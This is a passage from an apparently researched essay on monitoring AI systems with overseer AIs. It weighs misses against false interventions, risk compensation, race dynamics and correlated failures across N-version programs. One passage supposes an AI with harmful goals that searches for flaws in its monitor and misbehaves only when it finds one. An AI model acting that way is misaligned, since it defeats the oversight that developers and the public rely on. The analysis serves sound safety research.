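In the first half, which covers misses, c₁ is the loss from a miss, F is how often the working system fails, and q₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures. In the second half, which covers false interventions, c₂ is the loss from each one, G is the rate at which an imperfect monitor makes them, and q₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in parts the monitor shares with the working system, such as sensors.

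A miss can happen only when the working system fails, which is already rare, so even a modest q₁ of 10⁻³ greatly reduces the risk from misses. A false intervention can happen at any time while everything is working, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest that q₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ unless false interventions do little harm. Testing that supports a value of G around 10⁻³ could relax the requirement on q₂ to about 10⁻³.

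In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 made a harmful false intervention. It watched for faults in a data connection and treated any reading of a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of one. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover. Proving that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented this, because it worked as specified.

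Attempts to avoid false interventions can make a monitor miss real problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computers that should have moved the fuel had faults. An independent device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the independent warning depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

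In both cases, a monitor can perfectly detect the property it checks for, a fast roll or a low tank, but how well that property indicates real danger varies from one occasion to the next. The perfection argument was meant to eliminate difficulty that varies in this way, but the choice of what to monitor reintroduces it.

### Whether an overseer AI can claim possible perfection

A claim of possible perfection needs strong support. Littlewood and Rushby mention a formal specification that captures the critical safety properties, a proof that the software meets it, and failure-free tests. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole component.

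Today's overseer AIs cannot meet that standard. Two of the judges in Yang's study each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, so they are certainly imperfect, and q, the probability of imperfection, equals 1. The bound pA × q then becomes pA, the failure rate with no monitor. The overseer may still prevent many failures, but the perfection argument doesn't account for them, so its developers still have to measure covariance.

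Even if a better overseer made no mistakes in testing, it would be hard to show that it never will. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, and that this is infeasible for AI that learns from examples because its inner workings are opaque. Testing cannot replace that understanding. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) notes that under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successful tests need not raise confidence that a component is perfect, because one with a tiny failure rate would produce the same run.

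They propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the component will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system might face two real demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failures in those 100 demands, its probability of failure on demand has to be about 10⁻⁴. An overseer AI that faced 10,000 real dangers would need about 10⁻⁶ for the same chance. By ordinary statistics, it takes roughly 30,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of even 10⁻⁴, and the tests have to resemble real use, which is hard to achieve when people keep inventing new attacks.

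The argument is also weaker for AI, because its third step assumes that a flaw in the monitor doesn't make the main system any more likely to fail. Nuclear and aircraft equipment doesn't look for flaws in its monitor, but an AI with harmful goals might, and it might misbehave only if it found one. In the worst case, it would misbehave whenever a flaw existed. The bound would then rise from pA × q to q, so safety would depend entirely on the monitor, and the main system's good record would no longer lower the bound.

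A simple guard around the overseer could more plausibly be perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers in which simpler or different systems guard the AI-based guards, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully analyse. A short program that blocks any payment above £1,000 could well be perfect at that job, but it would not stop an AI agent from emptying the account in payments of £900. Many dangers are also harder to define than a large payment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that correct behaviour is hard to specify for general-purpose AI agents.

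They also call for AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. But a monitor doesn't have to be more reliable than the system to reduce misses, as long as it sometimes succeeds where the system fails. The monitor in the worked example missed 5.9% of dangers while the system failed on only 1.1% of cases, and it still prevented over half the failures. An unreliable monitor can be worse than none because of its false interventions.

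### The break-even point

A monitor is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. Leaving aside its running costs, and assuming that every correct intervention works, the two sides are

harm prevented = dangerous actions × detection rate × cost of a miss

harm caused = harmless actions × false-intervention rate × cost of a false intervention.

Suppose that an AI agent takes one million actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor detects 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 dangers and makes about 10,000 false interventions. It therefore helps only if

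9 × cost of a miss > 10,000 × cost of a false intervention,

which means that a false intervention must cost less than about 1/1,100 of a miss.

How demanding this condition is depends on what the monitor does. Suppose a miss costs £1 million. If each false intervention wastes £5 of somebody's time, the monitor prevents £9 million of harm for £50,000. If each false intervention halts a production line at a cost of £10,000, a monitor with the same accuracy does £100 million of damage to prevent the same £9 million.

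Whether a monitor helps depends as much on how rare danger is as on how accurate the monitor is. If developers made the agent ten times safer, so that only one action in a million was dangerous, the same monitor would have to meet a limit of about 1/11,000. A monitor that helps on a dangerous system can therefore become harmful as the system gets safer. This may partly explain why the monitors in *RESCUE* showed no benefit on robots that were already competent.

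Shared difficulty makes the condition stricter too. If the monitor catches only 54% of the dangers that the system actually produces, as in the earlier example, it stops 5.4 of the 10, and the limit falls to about 1/1,900. Interventions that come too late or don't work lower the limit further.

Developers can change the balance by adjusting the threshold or adding a second monitor. The table assumes that two monitors have the same error rates and fail independently.

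| Arrangement | Dangers caught | False interventions | Highest acceptable cost of a false intervention, as a share of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 1/1,100 |
| One stricter monitor (50% detection, 0.01% false interventions) | 5 | 100 | 1/20 |
| Two monitors, either can intervene | 9.9 | 19,900 | 1/2,000 |
| Two monitors, both must agree | 8.1 | 100 | 1/12 |
| Block everything | 10 | 999,990 | 1/100,000 |

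*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case in the last row, where a monitor strict enough to let nothing through makes a system safe but useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost separately, which would expose this problem.

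The stricter monitor catches fewer dangers but is worth using in many more situations. If a false intervention does 1/1,000 as much harm as a miss, the original monitor does slightly more harm than good, while the stricter one prevents harm equal to nearly five misses. If a false intervention does only 1/10,000 as much harm as a miss, the original monitor is better because its extra detections outweigh its extra mistakes.

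The table shows that defence in depth is less beneficial when false interventions are counted as well as misses. If either of two monitors can intervene, the second helps only by catching dangers that the first missed. Here it catches 0.9 more dangers on average but makes about 9,900 more false interventions, so adding it makes sense only if a false intervention does less than 1/11,000 as much harm as a miss. If the two monitors tend to miss the same dangers, the second catches even fewer additional ones. Requiring both monitors to agree before intervening removes most of the false interventions, but only if they don't make the same mistakes about harmless actions.

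The condition is hardest to meet for a guard as powerful as Goertzel's AI Nanny. Such a guard could allow a catastrophe by missing a danger, but because it can take over factories or shut down power grids, it might also cause one by intervening mistakenly. If a miss and a false intervention are equally harmful, the guard has to stop more real dangers than it makes false interventions. With 10 dangerous actions in a million and 90% detection, it would stop nine, so its false-intervention rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.0009%.

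## How a safeguard changes the risks that people and developers take

The break-even calculations assumed that an AI agent takes the same million actions, ten of them dangerous, with or without a monitor. But with a monitor, people may give the agent riskier jobs, check its work less often or release the next version sooner. If they respond by letting the agent attempt more than ten times as many dangerous actions, a monitor that catches 90% of them will let through more harm than there would have been without it.

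### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways added protection can backfire: hidden common causes, shirking and overcompensation.

Adding a component can introduce a hidden common cause that makes several components fail together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of jet engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine fails on 1% of flights, far more often than a real one, and the plane can fly on any single engine, the chance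 of losing the plane is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. An extra guard at a nuclear site poses a similar risk, because any new hire might secretly work for the attackers.

Shirking happens when people take less care because they know somebody else is checking. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses Sagan's view that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (Bowron, 1998), official investigators found that the second pilot never told the first that he couldn't positively identify them. The investigators also blamed unclear guidance from commanders, poor coordination between the Army and the Air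 Force, and mistakes by the crew of a radar plane, so shirking was at most one cause among several.

Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because there is a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold might stop a seal in a booster rocket from closing in time. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the rocket, had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle was lost. Pressure on NASA to launch, or a NASA engineering culture that had come to accept such risks, could also explain the decision, and it is hard to tell from one case which mattered most.

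### How strong the effects are

Sagan's cases show that adding guards can backfire, but not that it usually does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the outcome depends heavily on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards, then falls to 56% with five and zero with six.

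Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by a fixed factor. Five guards together are then 92% effective if the factor is 0.85, and 99% effective if it is 0.95. He found this more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, which would be strange if six guards were useless.

Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can make each guard more effective. Guards are more likely to stay and fight, rather than run away, if they expect to win. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. There is no public data on which effects are stronger, so Bunn proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that the pitfalls of redundancy had been given too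 much weight.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation where managers keep hiring guards until security seems good enough. The results supported two of the ideas, but only the hidden common cause, in this case infiltration by terrorists, made security fall by itself. Managers hired guards faster than they could control them, so security improved for a while and then fell before it reached the target.

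Shirking forced managers to hire more guards to get the same protection, which wasted guards and made infiltration worse. Shirking alone didn't make the site less secure. That result depends partly on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, so enough hiring always makes up for the shirking.

Overcompensation didn't backfire on its own either. When security looked good, the managers opened more risky facilities, and when it looked bad, they used them less. This kept security close to the target but left the system vulnerable to infiltration, no matter how weak the terrorists were at the start. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers notice a fall in security after some months. If the danger is a rare AI disaster, developers may get no such warning, so overcompensation could be worse for them than in the simulation.

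The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand managers' capacity to control guards as the number of guards grew. For AI monitors, that would mean that whenever developers add monitors, they also add people and tools to check them.

### Seat belts and aspirin bottles

Economists call this response risk compensation. Later work on seat belts is more encouraging than Peltzman's argument about riskier driving. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that passed belt laws at different times. If belted drivers took more chances, deaths should have risen among pedestrians and others the belts don't protect. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this, and belt use reduced road deaths overall, although by less than the government had estimated.

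Sagan cites product safety research that found a worse result. Laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles reportedly led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. One possible reason for the difference is that a careless driver still risks an expensive and painful crash, while leaving a bottle on the table is convenient and usually has no consequences. If so, compensation may be strongest where the precaution people drop is a nuisance and the danger is out of sight. Checking the work of a reliable AI system fits that description quite well.

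A seat belt law that saves drivers' lives overall can still harm pedestrians if it leads to more crashes, because belts protect only the people wearing them. People who never chose to use an AI system could be harmed in the same way if a safeguard leads the system's developer to take more risks.

People may also respond to a safeguard by disabling it. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) adds this response to Sagan's list. If a locked door slows people down, the most dedicated workers will prop it open, because they have to finish the job today and the security risk seems remote. An AI monitor that keeps stopping harmless actions gives its users the same reason to disable it.

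### People who supervise reliable machines

Many AI safeguards rely on a person to act on a warning or catch what the machine misses. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* explained why that person's job gets harder as the machine improves. Designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest, including the rare failures. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skills they need to take over. Operators may therefore need more training when the automatic system is very good.

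Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it with a simulated flying task, in which some participants had an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

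In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI generally did better than people working alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding a human supervisor to an AI system that already outperforms the supervisor may therefore make the system's decisions worse, unless the supervisor can tell which decisions to leave alone.

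*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight. Handover requires a person to take control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct the AI's mistakes and accept its good decisions reliably enough that the two together do better than either alone. Vaccaro's results suggest that synergy is uncommon.

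The framework also recommends several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, a system designer might look for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the AI. Each person needs a clearly assigned task, which should reduce shirking because the radiologist can't assume that the designer is checking individual scans. The framework draws on research from several fields but doesn't test whether these layers work.

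### A safer climb and a worse fall

A safeguard could also do harm when everyone uses it properly. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will fall to her death instead of breaking a few bones.

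They apply the same reasoning to AI, and define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths:

1. AI will eventually have a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.
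5. We therefore shouldn't adopt AI safety measures.

The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't let the scalpel become more dangerous.

The first premise is a very strong claim, because even a long series of risks need not make failure certain. If the chance of failure were 10% in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of a failure ever happening would be only about 19%. Cappelen and his co-authors call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "Optimistic Optimism", and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety takes a precision that doing damage doesn't. And even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety. These are good reasons to expect safety to be hard, but they don't make failure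 certain.

The second premise may eventually stop being true. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further doesn't make the fall worse. Similarly, if AI could already kill everyone, postponing the failure would give people more years of life without making the failure worse. The three philosophers accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument works only up to the point where a failure might cause that much damage, though they suggest that a powerful AI could do things worse than killing everyone.

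People could also weaken the second premise by making failures less harmful, which the paper calls mitigation. The philosophers reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, that undoing damage is harder than causing it, and that mitigation may delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they admit that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm from them. Handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, for example, because they would help the climber go higher and also let her catch herself if she fell. A monitor that can isolate a malfunctioning AI might work the same way.

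The third premise is plausible for a safeguard that only postpones failure, such as a filter that works on today's models but not on much stronger ones. It is false for a rule that slows the growth of AI's power. The size of the first failure may also be the wrong thing to focus on, since other failures can follow. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first successful attack will then be the much larger one on the town.

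The philosophers reply that AI disaster isn't certain in this way, and that a small early disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with their own argument that human organisations may learn too slowly from failures to keep up with AI. If people learn little from early failures, allowing those failures does little to prevent later ones. The case against safety measures therefore depends on people learning much more from small disasters than from anything else.

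The fourth premise is hard to reject, but it requires counting all of an action's effects. Safety measures might give people years of benefits from AI, including cures for diseases, before any failure. The philosophers consider this too speculative to rely on, since powerful AI could also create diseases.

The argument is therefore a poor reason to abandon safety measures in general, but it gives more reason to be suspicious of a safeguard that prevents small failures developers could learn from, encourages them to build more powerful systems, and then fails on those systems.

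### Cheaper safety in a race

Cappelen and his co-authors also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner. Formal models of competition can test whether this makes sense. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which draws on a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues, models what happens if researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every developer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, because its effect depends on how people deploy and govern it.

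*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, presents a related model in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps it beat its rivals. Cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more of it. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful.

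An example shows how a safeguard can increase total risk. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 70% chance. The loser gets nothing, and neither developer gets anything if there is a disaster. Now suppose a new safeguard halves both disaster risks.

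| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff before the safeguard | Expected payoff after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 45 | 47.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 24 | 52 |
| Careful | Fast | 18 | 19 |
| Fast | Fast | 15 | 32.5 |

Before the safeguard is introduced, each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both are careful and the risk of disaster is 10%. The safeguard makes being fast the better choice, whatever the rival does, so both developers are fast and the risk rises to 35%. Each developer's expected payoff also falls, from 45 to 32.5.

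Total risk rises if the safeguard makes the fast choice worthwhile and that choice, even with the safeguard, is more dangerous than the careful choice was without it. If the safeguard removes a fraction r of the risk, the second part of this condition is

(1 − r) × risk when fast > old risk when careful.

A moderately good safeguard can be worse than either a weak or an excellent one. In the example, if a safeguard removes less than about 41% of the risk, neither developer has a reason to stop being careful while the other is careful. If it removes between 41% and 86%, a disaster becomes more likely than it was without the safeguard. If it removes 90%, both developers still go fast, but the risk of disaster falls to 7%.

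The result also depends on how much the developers mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a race model by Armstrong and colleagues that includes "enmity", a measure of how bad a developer considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. The example above assumes maximum enmity, since losing to a safe rival is worth no more than a disaster. If each developer instead valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, staying careful against a careful rival would be worth about 71 after the safeguard, and switching to fast would be worth only 61.5. Two developers who began carefully would have no reason to change.

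Other models also suggest that danger can discourage racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their systems' capabilities. A safeguard that lowers the risk without making capabilities more visible could therefore encourage a race.

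Real people may respond less to the level of danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but added to a player's own risk, and falling behind led people to choose them. If companies behave similarly, a safeguard might do less to start a race than a rival's sudden lead. However, the experiment was a simplified game, and companies also have employees, regulators and reputations to consider.

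Rules on speed can change the outcome too. If an enforceable rule required both developers in the example to stay careful, the same safeguard would reduce the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%.

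## What accident statistics and software experiments show about safety engineering

Airlines and nuclear plants have used layered safeguards for decades, long enough to count how often the layers failed. Software engineers have also tested whether people who build the same safeguard separately make the same mistakes.

### The long record in aviation and nuclear power

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in a 2024 study that a passenger's chance of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold drop. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one per six million.

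Safeguards deserve some of the credit, but nobody can tell exactly how much from the overall accident rate, because over the same period engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and crash investigations led to new rules. It is more informative to compare one type of accident before and after engineers add a safeguard against it, or to look at particular occasions when the safeguard prevented a crash.

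The nuclear record is harder to interpret because there have been so few accidents. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. The world's power reactors have now run for somewhat more than 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Some lists add partial melts at small early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

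Three accidents don't refute the estimate by themselves. If the expected number is one, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time, and Rasmussen's team studied two American designs, not the Soviet one at Chernobyl. Fukushima is harder to reconcile with the estimate because three cores melted there, bringing the total to five, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. A calculation for a single reactor doesn't account for a wave that disables three at once. Three accidents are also too few to show whether the safeguards operators added after each one worked, though they probably helped.

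### Safeguards that steer aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Studies for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that Europe could expect a mid-air collision about once every three years with the version then in use, and that a revised version would cut the risk by a factor of four. The estimates come from models based on recorded flight data, because real collisions are too rare to count. Some pilots had responded to an instruction to adjust vertical speed by changing it in the wrong direction, and one of the revisions replaced that instruction with one to level off.

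The evidence is more direct for fighter aircraft, which sometimes hit the ground while working properly. The pilot may have fainted under high acceleration, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, such crashes are the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters.

Engineers first put six different warning systems on the F-16, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. The systems also tended to warn too early, which annoyed pilots so much that they ignored the warnings or switched the systems off.

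The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in late 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. The F-35 version uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then gives back control.

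Three requirements govern the design, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight or push the aircraft or pilot beyond their limits.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* defends making crash prevention the system's lowest priority, below avoiding nuisance warnings.

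The reason is clearer given how rarely the system needs to act. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the service life of more than 3,200 aircraft. If each aircraft flies 8,000 hours, that is about one save per million flight hours. Even if the system pulled up unnecessarily only once in 100,000 hours, it would do so about ten times for every save, and a sudden climb in close formation could itself cause a collision. Unnecessary climbs might also lead pilots to switch the system off, as they did with the warnings.

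The main way to avoid nuisance activations is to start the recovery late. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, when a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up already. If the pilot hasn't acted by then, that is good evidence that something is wrong. But a late recovery leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes small changes since 2010 to the path predictions, altitude buffers and recovery manoeuvre that widened the protection and made nuisance activations less likely.

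*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported that the system had four confirmed saves by September 2016. Later Air Force counts put the number of pilots saved above ten. The evidence is unusually strong for a safeguard, because the flight recording can show an unconscious pilot heading for the ground and the system pulling the aircraft up. The Air Force has publicised the saves much more than the nuisance activations, so outsiders can be surer of the system's benefits than of its drawbacks.

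### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Defence in depth needs several safeguards that fail in different situations. N-version programming is one attempt to provide them. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, three fairly reliable ones can make a very reliable system.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and had 15 worked examples. Each finished program had to pass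 a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any mismatch as a failure. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

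Two or more of the programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

To test whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson used the formula

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

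n is the number of inputs, K is the number on which at least two programs failed, and P is the probability that at least two programs fail on any one input if failures are independent. They calculated P from each program's failure rate. A z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and theirs was 100.51.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

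Programs also failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. The covariance formula describes this kind of shared difficulty, which a search for identical mistakes would not find.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They said the student programmers had worked casually, the acceptance test was too short and the program was too small. In their own experiments, which had stricter rules, identical faults were rare.

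Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, though they acknowledged that its inputs may have been harder. The critics had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, and had published no test of independence. A later study led by NASA, with one of the critics on the team, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. All the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. One student with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that shared failures with that of a student who had none.

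The reply is convincing about independence. The critics had a better point about scale, because the longest program had about 1,000 lines and real control software can have millions. Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other applications.

They also never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and three versions voting failed on about 40, which is roughly 18 times better. But the individual failure rates imply that if the versions had failed independently, a vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

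### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

| | Student programs | AI-written programs |
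|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, one version | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three versions voting | 40 | 131 |

The AI-written programs were more reliable individually, but voting improved their reliability by a factor of only three, instead of 18. One geometric mistake explains most of this difference. Many agents needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Among pairs of programs from different agents that both failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

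About two-thirds of the trios of programs never failed, and none failed more than 419 times. Nearly all the remaining failures came from trios that failed about 419 times each. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one program made but did little about the one mistake that many programs shared.

Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their average somewhat overstates the gain, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-version failures, and voting is good at overruling one bad program. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average, not very far above the 131 for trios.

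They also trace some failures to an ambiguity in how the specification describes angles, although Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity had caused none of the common faults they examined. Extra versions of a program can't be relied on to make up for a faulty specification, because they are all written from it. The same is true of AI monitors that all work from the same badly written policy.

Evidence from one program specification is limited, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models and five languages. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The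 choice of model made much more difference than the programming language or the wording of the request.

Writing code is a different task from spotting dangerous behaviour, so these percentages may not carry over to overseer AIs. Even so, asking one model to judge an action several times is likely to add less than asking models from different developers. Combining safeguards that work in different ways, like Yang's rule-based filter and AI judge, may be better still.

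Knight and Leveson suggested borrowing another practice from hardware engineers, who look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. For AI monitors, that would mean running all of them on the same dangerous cases, recording which cases they miss together, and finding out why.

### What testing can prove

Testing can show that a safeguard is fairly reliable much more easily than it can show that it is extremely reliable. Suppose a safeguard passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result comes from

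(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n hours of testing without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. American aviation rules require failures of an airliner's critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

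| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from a real program, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

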